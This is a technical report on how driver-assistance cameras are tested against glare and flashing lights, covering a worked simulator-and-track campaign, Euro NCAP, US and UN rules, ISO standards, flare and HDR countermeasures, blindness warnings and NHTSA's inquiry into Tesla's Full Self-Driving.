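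In the simulator, a lamp hides the stopped car at 24,000 candela or more if the windscreen is clean, and at 6,000 or more if it is dirty. The camera needs four frames to recover after each flash. The tracker confirms the car in time at one or two flashes a second, but can't confirm it at four, because the camera never gets four clear frames in a row.

The team picks three points for real tests. The worst is the strongest lamp at four flashes a second. The other two are borderline points at two flashes a second. The 24,000-candela lamp leaves only five clear frames between flashes, one more than the tracker needs. The simulated tracker confirms the car within 0.57 seconds, apparently with time to spare, but a small error in the recovery time could change that result. The 12,000-candela lamp is just too weak to hide the car when the glass is clean.

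The team draws the fourth point at random from the simulated passes, to check the simulator where it seems reliable. The point drawn is a 24,000-candela lamp flashing once a second. Euro NCAP similarly verifies some manufacturers' predictions with randomly chosen track tests, as Palao and colleagues describe.

In a bench check, the team places the production camera behind a piece of clean windscreen and reproduces the light levels with a calibrated lamp. The stray light agrees well with the simulation, but the camera takes seven frames to recover instead of the simulated four. The table shows the effect of this longer recovery for any lamp strong enough to hide the car.

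| Flashes per second | Clear frames between flashes, first model | Longest time to confirm, first model | Clear frames, corrected model | Longest time to confirm, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.77 s | 11 | 0.87 s |
| 2 | 5 | 0.57 s | 2 | Not confirmed |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | Not confirmed | 0 | Not confirmed |

An error of three frames, or 0.1 seconds, changes the result at two flashes a second from a comfortable pass to a failure. The team corrects the model and repeats the sweep before booking the track.

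For each of the four points, the team drives 20 track runs with the lights on and 20 with them off, in alternating order and with a clean windscreen. The 160 runs take about 13 hours, spread over two nights. The team logs the tracker's output and the brake command, and uses a photodiode beside the lens to check that the light was as planned.

| Lamp | Corrected prediction | Confirmed in time, lights off | Confirmed in time, lights on |
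|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 candela, 4 flashes a second | Fail | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 24,000 candela, 2 flashes a second | Fail | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 12,000 candela, 2 flashes a second | Pass | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 24,000 candela, 1 flash a second | Pass | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The simulator's predictions are correct for three of the four points, but they overestimate detection performance with the 12,000-candela lamp. If that lamp had made no difference, the chance of all four failures occurring in the lights-on runs would be about 5%, which is fairly good evidence that the light caused them. The recorded pictures show more glare than the clean simulation and less than the dirty one, so the team concludes that the car's windscreen scatters more light than the sample on the bench.

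The requirement allows failure in at most 1% of runs. At that rate, four or more failures in 20 runs would occur less than once in 20,000 such tests, so the system does not meet the requirement at this test point, whatever the cause. The 20 successes at one flash a second are much weaker evidence, since they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 14%.

The team rejects the system for this scenario and asks the developers to speed up the exposure control. At two flashes a second, a camera that recovered in three frames would have six clear frames between flashes, enough to confirm the stopped car. At four flashes a second, the lamp is off for only four and a half frames between flashes, so even a very fast recovery would barely help. For that faster rate, the developers have to change the tracker so that it can combine detections across flashes, or make the car slow down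 when it loses its view. After either change, the team repeats the bench check, the sweep and all four track points.

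## What do current rating protocols, regulations and standards test?

In January 2026, Euro NCAP added glare from a low sun and from oncoming headlights to its crash avoidance rating. Neither test condition includes a flashing lamp. The main legal tests of automatic emergency braking, in the United States and under UN rules, do not include driving into a low sun.

The glare conditions are part of a revision that Euro NCAP (2025) called its largest since the overall star rating began in 2009. In its braking tests, a car drives at a set speed towards a dummy vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has a grid of speeds and impact points for each type of collision. The manufacturer predicts the result for every cell, and a laboratory checks a few cells at random.

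A robustness layer is a change to one of these standard tests, such as a faster pedestrian or a parked car near the road. The random checks include layers that change how the target moves, but never layers that add glare.

### A pedestrian in front of oncoming headlights

Euro NCAP describes two track layouts for headlight glare. In both, the test car drives along a street-lit road at night while a pedestrian dummy crosses its path. An oncoming car is stopped in the next lane with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the dummy's path. In the first layout, the dummy runs from the far side of the road at 8 km/h. In the second, it walks from the near side at 5 km/h. In the standard versions, the test car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h.

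The two layouts put the light in different places relative to the dummy. If the stopped car is 2 metres beyond the dummy's path, its headlights are 1.3 metres apart, and the test car approaches at 60 km/h, the test car's camera sees the running dummy pass in front of one headlight about 1.8 seconds before the expected impact and the other about 1.2 seconds before. By then the test car is about 20 metres from the dummy's path and needs 17 metres to stop at 8 m/s², which leaves little room to delay braking until the dummy is clear of the light. The dummy from the near side doesn't pass in front of the headlights before the impact, so the glare stays beside it.

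Euro NCAP doesn't specify the headlights' luminous intensity, height or aim, or the illuminance at the test car's lens. It is much stricter about other parts of the test. When a parked car has to hide a child from view, for example, the front edge of the smaller car's bonnet must be between 650 and 850 millimetres high.

The street lighting also has narrow limits. Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) sets an average of 16 to 22 lux along the test car's path when the pedestrian comes from the near side, and 20 to 30 lux from the far side. The background light must be below 1 lux, and the street lamps must not dazzle the car's sensors. Laboratories take these readings within 20 centimetres of the ground, so the readings don't measure how much light reaches the camera. Two laboratories could have nearly the same street lighting and still use headlights of very different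 strength.

The street lighting probably makes the test easier. Feldman and colleagues and Domeke and colleagues both found that flashing lamps did less harm in brighter surroundings, and the same may be true of headlights. A car that passes the test on a lit street might therefore fail on an unlit road. The headlights also stay on throughout the run, so the camera has time to adapt. It would not have that time if an oncoming car appeared over the top of a hill.

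The pass condition is lenient. Euro NCAP grades each run by the speed at which the car hits the dummy. For an approach at 60 km/h, the colours are:

| Colour | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| Green | No collision |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h |
| Orange | Up to 20 km/h |
| Brown | Up to 30 km/h |
| Red | Over 30 km/h |

When the test includes headlight glare, any colour except red counts as a pass. A car can therefore pass after hitting the dummy at 30 km/h, even if it would have avoided the dummy without the glare. The test also assesses the whole car, not the camera alone, so a car with radar could pass even if the headlights had blinded its camera.

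### Sun glare and the manufacturer's own recordings

Euro NCAP awards points for sun glare based on evidence from real roads that the manufacturer submits, not on track tests. Its standard daytime tests require more than 2,000 lux of uniform daylight, and the laboratory must not drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight.

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) specifies at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, for every category the manufacturer claims its system can detect in glare. A full claim for sun glare covers cars, motorcycles, cyclists, pedestrians and lane boundaries, so the minimum is 15 clips, which total at most 75 seconds of video. A claim for headlight glare covers only pedestrians and needs at least three clips.

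The manufacturer chooses the clips, so they can show that detection in glare is possible, but not how often it fails. A manufacturer could find three good clips even for a system that fails half the time.

The template also has fields for detection rate, classification accuracy and false activations. These figures would be more informative, but manufacturers can leave them out if they are unavailable or commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP judges whether the manufacturer has made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to validate the system, and does not compare the figures with set limits. It accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer gives a technical explanation.

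Even a completed template could leave the amount of glare unclear. It records the distance driven and the shares of day and night, clear and cloudy skies, and dry, wet and snowy roads, but has no field for the sun's height or direction. A manufacturer could report 100,000 kilometres in clear daylight that included very little driving towards a low sun.

The manufacturer must also declare that the car uses the same strategy to avoid a collision in glare as in the rated test. A system could detect a pedestrian in glare but wait longer before braking, to avoid reacting to a false detection, and the clips alone wouldn't show that delay.

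Palao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on manufacturers' evidence makes the programme "not fully independent" for these layers. They call the arrangement transitional and say work on alternatives is under way.

### Less than one point out of 60

The frontal collision tests are worth 60 points, of which robustness layers account for six. Each type of collision has its own share of the six points, divided equally among the layers that apply to it. For a pedestrian crossing from the near side, for example, ten layers share 0.125 points, so each is worth 0.0125. Adding up the shares for glare gives these totals:

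| Layer | Where it applies | Evidence | Points out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | All collision types, in daytime | Manufacturer's road data | About 0.75 |
| Headlight glare | Four types of pedestrian collision, at night | Manufacturer's road data, with a track test on request | About 0.09 |

A manufacturer that makes no claim about either kind of glare loses about 0.8 points, or 1.4% of the total, so it has little reason to redesign a camera for those points alone. A car also has to earn at least half the standard points for a type of collision before any of its layers count.

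The headlight layer doesn't apply to tests with cars, motorcycles or cyclists. Of the four pedestrian collision scenarios, the published track layouts cover only the two in which an adult crosses the road in full view. They leave out a child who emerges from behind parked cars and an adult who walks along the road ahead of the test car. The standard night test for that last scenario has no street lighting, so adding headlight glare could make it much harder.

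Palao and colleagues accept that a car can earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, because the layers carry so few points. They expect future protocol updates to give the layers more weight, and Euro NCAP plans the next update for 2029.

### Why Euro NCAP introduced the layers

Euro NCAP had found that some cars did well in a test's exact conditions but much worse after a small, realistic change. Manufacturers have a reason to tune a system to a fixed test, and the resulting score can exaggerate how well the car protects people on real roads. A working group of laboratories, manufacturers and technical experts spent three years developing the layers from crash data and pilot tests.

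In the early trials, the researchers compared how four cars performed in standard tests and in altered versions of those tests. They dressed the pedestrian dummy in dark or high-visibility clothing, placed cones or parked cars near the road, turned the target vehicle and changed the car's steering. Changes to the target's movement or the car's steering caused large drops in performance more often than changes to what the sensors had to recognise.

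None of the trials listed in the paper tested glare. One had a stopped car facing the test car, as in the headlight layout, but the researchers classed it as clutter. The trials are good evidence that small changes matter, but they don't show how much performance a car loses in glare.

An early draft of the programme had more glare tests than the final version. It listed night-time glare from a car in the next lane as an alternative to low sun, and attributed this condition to JNCAP, the Japanese rating programme. It applied the condition to stationary and moving cars, motorcycles and cyclists as well as pedestrians.

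Crash data support using crossing pedestrians in the headlight test. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues analysed German and Swedish crash records in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, as part of a project that contributed to Euro NCAP's test layouts. Crashes in which a car drove straight ahead and a pedestrian crossed its path accounted for 52% to 69% of all car-to-pedestrian crashes and 63% to 82% of the fatal ones. In a set of 79 fatal crossing crashes in Sweden, 57% happened at night, dusk or dawn. The figures don't show how many of the crashes involved glare.

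*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* concludes that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting control software, without buying better sensors. That conclusion doesn't extend to glare, which the study didn't test. It left out sun glare because a laboratory can't reproduce it on a track, and it used vehicles as targets, to which the headlight layer doesn't apply.

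### Legal braking tests avoid the low sun

The US standard for automatic emergency braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It applies to cars and other vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms, and a vehicle passes a braking test only if it doesn't touch the target. UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the United States use, instead sets a maximum impact speed for each approach speed. The table compares the daylight test conditions in both with Euro NCAP's.

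| Test | Minimum daylight | Position of the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP standard tests | Over 2,000 lux | No driving towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight |
| FMVSS 127 | 2,000 lux | No driving within 25 degrees of the sun's direction, or directly away from it, when the sun is less than 15 degrees high |
| UN Regulation 152 | 1,000 lux for vehicle targets, 2,000 lux for pedestrians | No driving towards or away from a low sun |

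Besides restricting the test conditions, UN Regulation 152 applies its limits on impact speed only when the sensors are not blinded, for example by direct sunlight. A car whose emergency braking stops working in low sun can therefore still comply.

The exclusion in the American standard, FMVSS 127, is narrower because it gives exact angles. The camera in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* had a vertical field of view of 42 degrees. If such a camera points horizontally, its picture reaches 21 degrees above the horizon and would include the sun straight ahead at 18 degrees. FMVSS 127 allows a test with the sun in that position but doesn't require one, and it excludes tests with a lower sun, which appears closest to vehicles and pedestrians in the image.

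FMVSS 127 also requires pedestrian tests in darkness, with at most 0.2 lux of ambient light. The regulation defines ambient illumination as the light measured at the test surface, excluding light from the tested car. Like Euro NCAP's street-lighting figures, this is a measure of the light on the road, not the light entering the lens. The dark tests can reveal detectors that need more light, but they don't include a dazzling lamp.

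These exclusions make tests easier to repeat, and regulators can still act on glare in other ways. For example, NHTSA can investigate a possible safety defect that its braking test doesn't cover, as in its inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

The American standard's future is less certain than the UN regulation's. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of several petitions, clarifying the rules for collision warnings and correcting an error in one pedestrian test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a trade group for car manufacturers, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. *FMVSS 127* (Hulshof, 2026), a white paper from a maker of test equipment, reports that the case was still active in the first quarter of 2026 and that the compliance deadline remained September 1, 2029. The European Union has required emergency braking for other vehicles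 on all new cars since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

### UN rules for automated driving

A driver can take over when emergency braking fails in glare, but an automated driving system must handle glare without help, at least until the driver responds. UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. It requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its detection range and compensate for them. The system can do this by staying off, handing control back to the driver or slowing down.

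This comes closer to a requirement for temporary blinding than anything in the braking regulations, because it covers the response to poor visibility as well as detection in good conditions. But the regulation doesn't state how bright a light the system must handle or how quickly it must detect that it has been blinded. Its track tests include lane keeping, stopping for an obstacle and reacting to a vehicle that cuts in, but they don't prescribe a source of glare.

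UN guidelines for assessing automated driving divide the evidence among several methods:

- Simulation covers large numbers of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage.
- Track tests examine a smaller number of situations with real vehicles and help to check the simulation.
- Road tests show how the system behaves in ordinary traffic.
- An audit examines the manufacturer's safety processes and its argument that the system is safe.
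- Monitoring after the system goes on sale looks for problems that the earlier evidence missed.

A manufacturer could submit simulations and track tests of temporary blinding like those in the worked campaign, or an assessor could ask for them. But no light is prescribed, so flashing lamps will be tested only if the manufacturer or the assessor thinks of them.

The UN forum for vehicle regulations planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, supported by audits and tests, instead of a fixed list of track tests. This approach suits systems that operate in very different places, but it leaves the manufacturer to choose most of the numerical values.

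### What the technical standards contribute

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any part failing. A camera that stops detecting a pedestrian in front of a low sun may be working exactly as designed. The standard calls the low sun a triggering condition, meaning a circumstance that exposes a limit of the system and can lead to a hazard.

ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to identify such conditions, estimate the risk, improve the system where necessary and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also separates known hazardous situations from those the manufacturer has not yet discovered. Testing with a known police light helps reduce the known situations, while road recordings that reveal an unfamiliar roadwork lamp help reduce the undiscovered ones. The manufacturer chooses the light levels, the number of tests and the acceptable failure rate.

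ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common vocabulary for an operational design domain, including terms for daylight, darkness, artificial lighting and the position of the sun. A manufacturer could use these terms to limit a system to roads where the sun is behind the car or high in the sky, but the standard doesn't determine whether that limit is sensible.

IEEE 2020 gives manufacturers and their suppliers shared methods for measuring a camera's flare, dynamic range and flicker, including the flicker measure for pulsed LEDs described earlier. A car manufacturer can then compare test results from two camera suppliers, because both used the same methods. The standard doesn't set a minimum score.

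To test detection of the stopped car behind flashing police lights from the worked campaign, a manufacturer can describe the road and the darkness with ISO 34503, measure the camera's flare with IEEE 2020, and treat the lights as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. The manufacturer still has to choose the lights' peak intensity and flash rate, and the 1.2-second limit for confirming the car.

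The table shows what each document sets for a test with glare or flashing light.

| Document | Intensity | Duration | Flashing | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, headlight glare | No | No, the lights stay on | No | Any result except red |
| Euro NCAP, sun glare | No | No | No | Function stays available, judged from the manufacturer's evidence |
| FMVSS 127 | Ambient light only | No | No | No contact with the target, but low sun excluded |
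| UN Regulation 152 | Ambient light only | No | No | Maximum impact speed, but blinding excluded |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | No | No | System must compensate for a shorter detection range, with no figure for glare |
| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides |
| ISO 34503 | Terms for describing light | No | No | None |
| IEEE 2020 | For camera measurements | No | Pulsed LEDs | None |

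## How are countermeasures and blindness warnings tested?

A manufacturer whose car fails in glare can change the camera or the software so that the car still detects obstacles. It can also add a function that detects when the cameras are blind and then warns the driver or slows the car. To test whether a camera or software change improves obstacle detection, the tester repeats the same blinding runs with and without it and counts missed obstacles and false detections. A blindness warning needs a different test, because it can work perfectly even when the car misses every obstacle. The tester checks whether the warning comes in time and only when the driver needs it.

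### Removing flare from the picture

Researchers have trained several neural networks to remove lens flare from photographs. They usually judge the results by image quality, such as how closely the cleaned picture matches one without flare. Feldman and colleagues tested whether flare removal also helps detectors by running their YouTube footage of real emergency vehicles through four removal methods and then through two detectors. The table shows the detectors' average confidence scores and the time each method took per frame on the slower of two graphics cards.

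| Flare removal method | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 | – |
| HTNN | 0.59 | 0.49 | 19 ms |
| Flare7K++ | 0.57 | 0.51 | 70 ms |
| Flare7K | 0.57 | 0.30 | 70 ms |
| ILFR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 167 ms |

The largest gain was 0.01, and all four methods lowered Faster R-CNN's average. One plausible reason is that a flare remover can't recover detail that the sensor never recorded, so it fills the area with a guess, which may look natural to a person but lack the edges that a detector relies on. The detectors had also never trained on pictures cleaned this way.

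Three of the methods are also too slow. At 30 frames a second, the system has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and these three took longer than that before detection started, even on the faster card.

### Retraining the detector

Feldman and colleagues then built their own remedy, Caracetamol. For each frame, a neural network produces a copy with the flare removed, and a retrained version of the detector searches that copy. The original detector searches the unaltered frame, so the system keeps everything it would have found without the remedy. Caracetamol then merges the two lists of detections.

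Few pictures of emergency lights at night were available for training, so the researchers took about 27,500 night pictures from a public collection of driving scenes and used a simple script to add red or blue lights at random positions. They made a second training set by having a neural network draw the lights. They trained the flare remover on about 1,000 pictures with emergency lights and 1,000 without.

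The table shows the average confidence on the YouTube footage, using the training set made by the script.

| Version | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Flare remover only | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Retraining only | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Caracetamol raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33 for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together. SSD gained only 0.07. Nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from retraining, while YOLOv3 needed both parts of the remedy. Testing each part of a remedy separately is therefore worthwhile, since one may add processing time without helping.

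Higher average confidence doesn't always mean that the system finds more obstacles. With Caracetamol, the share of YOLOv3's scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. A system with a detection threshold of 0.8 would have made fewer detections. The manufacturer would have to choose a new threshold, which requires knowing how many false detections each threshold lets through.

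The published measures don't include false detections. Caracetamol keeps all of the original detector's false detections, and the retrained copy can add more. A fair test would include runs with flashing lights and no obstacle, and would measure the longest gap in detection. It should also use footage that is entirely new to the system. The flare remover was trained partly on pictures from the same YouTube collection as the test footage.

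The reported speed of about 30 to 50 frames a second also needs checking on the car's own computer. The timings cover the flare remover and the retrained detector, but the complete system also runs the original detector. With YOLOv3 on the slower card, the flare remover and retrained detector together take 26 milliseconds, and the original detector takes another 21. If all three run one after the other, the system processes only about 21 frames a second.

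### HDR against a steady light

Kühr and colleagues tested high dynamic range (HDR) imaging as a defence in 2024. They placed a stop sign 10 metres from a small camera, with a laser rangefinder below the sign shining into the lens. Without the laser, the detector identified the sign with a confidence score of 0.9996. With the laser on, it missed the sign when HDR was off and detected it with a score of 0.9895 when HDR was on.

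HDR did not correct every error the laser caused. The laser also made the detector report a building as a train, with a score of 0.99 without HDR and 0.97 with it. A tester who checked only the stop sign would have missed this false detection. The experiment compared single pictures of one scene, so it shows that HDR can help but not how often it does.

HDR helps against steady light because its short exposure can stay below saturation. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and stray light adds 1,000 electrons per millisecond around a sign. The sign's white letters add 200 more per millisecond, and its darker background adds 100. In a 16-millisecond exposure, both areas collect more than 17,000 electrons, so both saturate and the letters vanish. In a 1-millisecond exposure, they collect 1,200 and 1,100. The difference of 100 is about three times the random noise, so the letters are still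 visible.

To combine the two exposures, the software multiplies the values from the short one by 16. Under steady light, the scaled values match those of the long exposure wherever neither has saturated. A pulse breaks this agreement. Suppose the steady lamp is off and a 1-millisecond pulse adds 8,000 electrons to the dark background:

| Pulse falls in | Long exposure | Short exposure after scaling |
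|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| The long exposure only | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| The short exposure only | 1,600 | 129,600 |

In the last two rows, the software has two very different values for the same area. Kühr and colleagues' result with a steady laser therefore doesn't show that their camera could handle pulses. Their camera was the wide-angle Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3, and Domeke and colleagues found that FLASH pulses darkened some frames from a Module 3.

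HDR has also helped in low sun, another steady source. Moumene and Benkedadra (2021) trained a neural network on HDR pictures to produce images for lane detection, and reported better detection of lane markings when the camera faced the sun. Lane markings are easier to predict from one frame to the next than pedestrians are, so the result may not carry over to obstacles.

### Discarding a spoiled exposure

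Software can protect HDR from pulses by finding the exposure that a pulse has spoiled and leaving it out. Domeke and colleagues' version compares the brightness of each of three exposures with the brightness expected from a clean or recent reference. If one differs too much, the software ignores it or gives it almost no weight, and builds the picture from the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated night scenes, always adding the disturbance to the longest exposure. The software found the spoiled exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

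These tests ran in a laboratory program because commercial cameras don't give access to their separate exposures. The researchers did not test a pulse that spoils two exposures or one that hits the short or medium exposure. In a real car, flashing may already have affected the recent frames that serve as a reference. A sudden harmless change, such as driving out of a tunnel, could also look like an attack.

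The detector may still miss a pedestrian even if the repaired picture has the correct brightness. The long exposure captures most of the detail in dark areas, where an unlit pedestrian would be. If the long exposure lasts 16 milliseconds and the medium one lasts 4, discarding the long one leaves a quarter of the light and roughly doubles the relative noise. The next test should therefore run a detector on repaired pictures of scenes with dark obstacles.

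The prototype took about 109 milliseconds for each set of exposures, which is longer than three frames at 30 frames a second. The researchers had not optimised the code, so a version built into the camera's hardware could be much faster.

They also suggest shifting the exposure times slightly at random, but did not test this. It might not reduce the number of spoiled frames, but it could stop a regular pulse from repeatedly spoiling the same exposure, which might shorten the dropouts.

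### Radar and other sensors as a backup

Radar and lidar are an obvious backup because they don't depend on the camera's picture, but the test evidence is thin. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* found that radar worked well in darkness but did not test it in glare. Mehra and colleagues' infrared camera did better in glare than the ordinary one, but they chose the scenes for that reason.

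Neither PaniCar nor FLASH tested a backup sensor against flashing light. Domeke and colleagues expect radar or lidar to reduce the risk, but warn that a system may keep using a degraded camera image if nothing marks it as faulty. Radar and lidar may also be unable to read a sign or detect the colour of a traffic light.

A working radar doesn't guarantee braking either. Many driver assistance systems ignore some stationary radar echoes, because bridges and road signs produce them too. This may be one reason Teslas with radar have hit parked emergency vehicles.

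The way a system combines its sensors can matter more than the sensors themselves. Suppose that in glare the camera detects a stopped car in 20% of runs and the radar detects it in 90%, independently of each other. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car brakes in 92% of runs. If both have to agree, it brakes in only 18%. SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, brakes only if the camera confirms what the radar detects. This prevents false braking in good light, but it means the radar can't serve as a backup when the camera is blinded.

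A tester can tell which kind of system a car has by repeating the blinding runs with the radar on and off, if the manufacturer provides a way to disable it. The runs also need harmless radar targets, such as a metal sign beside the road, because otherwise a car that brakes for every echo would get the best score.

### Noticing that the camera is blind

If obstacle detection can't be kept working, the car has to detect the failure. The simplest method is to look for glare in the image. *Let the sunshine in* (2020) combined two sun-glare detectors for cameras around a car, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A conventional method can look for large saturated areas, but a white van in sunlight can produce those too. The network can use the rest of the scene to distinguish glare from the van.

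Finding glare is only part of degradation detection. Glare at the edge of the picture may be harmless, while a pulse can blind an HDR camera by making its picture dark. A degradation detector therefore has to judge whether the system could still find an obstacle. Its test needs some runs in which the right response is no warning at all:

| Test run | Correct response | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
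| Glare hides an obstacle | Warning | Blindness goes unnoticed |
| Same lamp to one side, obstacle still detected | No warning | Any bright light triggers a warning |
| Pulses darken the HDR picture and hide an obstacle | Warning | The function looks only for bright areas |
| Repeated flashes with a few clear frames between them | Warning if the tracker can't confirm the obstacle | Each clear frame resets the function |
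| Unlit road without a lamp, obstacle still detected | No warning | The function mistakes darkness for blindness |

The fourth run matters for emergency lights. Suppose the function warns after one second of continuous blindness. In the corrected model of the worked campaign, a lamp flashing twice a second left only two clear frames in every 15. These were too few for the tracker to confirm the stopped car, but they would still reset the timer, so the driver would never get a warning. A function that instead measured the share of blind frames over the last second would get about 87%.

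A more sensitive blindness-warning function misses less blindness but gives more needless warnings. Suppose it checks the picture once a second, and the camera is blind for 10 seconds in an hour of driving. If the function detects 90% of the blind seconds and wrongly reports 1% of the others, it produces 9 correct reports and about 36 false ones. A driver who receives four false warnings for every correct one will probably start to ignore them.

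The function could wait for three positive checks in a row before it gives a warning. If the false reports were independent, this would leave about one false warning in 280 hours. But false reports tend to last, since the same white van may stay in front of the camera for a minute, so the benefit depends on what causes them. Waiting would also delay real warnings by two seconds, in which time a car at 25 m/s travels 50 metres.

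### The US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The main field case is Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it used a software update to add a way to detect degraded camera visibility.

NHTSA opened the inquiry *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on October 17, 2024. It covered about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles and listed four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In all four, something such as dust, fog or glare from the sun had made it hard to see the road.

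On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's new summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents for the agency to examine. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency also learned from Tesla's answers about further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

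The nine crashes are good evidence that warnings can come too late, but they don't show how often this happens. The summary doesn't give the number that involved glare, and fog or dust can hide an obstacle even from a camera that is working normally. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on June 28, 2024, a day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that the updated version also failed to warn drivers properly.

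Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's light measurements directly, before ordinary image processing. This could preserve detail that the processing would discard, but it can't restore detail in saturated pixels or separate stray light from light from the scene. A test would compare the same car with the function on and off, at light levels that saturate part of the image.

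NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, asks for test results of this kind. It also asks which cars and software versions have the function, and whether it would have helped in each crash. It requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object in good visibility, in fog, in smoke and in glare. A tester could use these distances to work out a safe speed for each condition.

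Several of the agency's questions concern the balance between missed blindness and needless warnings. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It also asks how many correct and false reports two versions of the degradation detection produced, and how many training images showed fog, glare or dust. Finally, it asks about software changes that reduced false detections and needless braking, and whether they increased missed detections.

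Electrek (2026) reported that the agency requested the records behind a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Although the document's title is suggestive, it is not a test result.

Most of Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. On August 6, NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension that gave Tesla until September 23 to answer the question about changes to reduce false detections. Tesla had said it needed more time to find the studies supporting those changes. The inquiry was still an engineering analysis, which the agency must carry out before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA had not ruled that the cars had a defect.

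### Timing a warning

The July letter also provides a useful template for testing any blindness warning. It asks Tesla for four time intervals in conditions that make FSD hand control back to the driver. A tester with access to the system's log can measure all four:

| Interval | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to recognition | Photodiode at the lens registers the light | Log shows that the system has recognised poor visibility |
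| Recognition to decision | Recognition in the log | Log shows the decision to stay on or disengage |
| Detection to alert | Recognition in the log | Video and sound recording of the driver's display shows the alert |
| Alert to disengagement | Alert on the recording | System stops steering or controlling speed |

The second and third intervals both start at recognition, so adding all four would count some time twice. The time from the first glare to the alert is the first interval plus the third. Without the log, a tester can still measure that total and the last interval, but can't tell whether a late warning came from slow recognition or a slow alert.

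The letter sets no limits for these intervals and gives no reaction time for drivers, although it asks Tesla for its research on the subject, so the tester has to choose a reaction time to set a limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres away when low sun blinds its camera. The driver takes 2 seconds to react to the alert and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 50 metres during the reaction and 52 metres while braking, so the alert has to come when the car is at least 102 metres, or 4.1 seconds, from the vehicle. That leaves at most 1.9 seconds between the start of the glare and the alert.

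In the first example below, the system recognises the glare after 0.8 seconds, decides 0.2 seconds later to disengage, and alerts the driver 0.3 seconds after recognition. The driver brakes 3.1 seconds after the glare began. The other two examples change one value each. The last column shows what happens if the car also slows gently by itself, at 2 m/s², from the alert onward.

| Example | Alert after | Driver brakes after | Car keeps its speed until then | Car slows gently from the alert |
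|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition in 0.8 s, reaction in 2 s | 1.1 s | 3.1 s | Stops 20 m short | Stops 40 m short |
| Recognition in 2.5 s, reaction in 2 s | 2.8 s | 4.8 s | Hits at 59 km/h | Hits at 21 km/h |
| Recognition in 0.8 s, reaction in 3.5 s | 1.1 s | 4.6 s | Hits at 52 km/h | Stops 20 m short |

Gentle braking makes up for the driver's slow response in the third example and removes most of the impact speed in the second. A test should record the four intervals and the control actions the car takes before it disengages, which are also requested in the letter.

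The table assumes that the system stays on until the driver brakes. If it disengaged one second after the alert, the car would travel 25 metres over the next second with neither the system nor the driver in control. The system should therefore stay on after the alert for at least as long as the slowest reaction the manufacturer wants to allow for.

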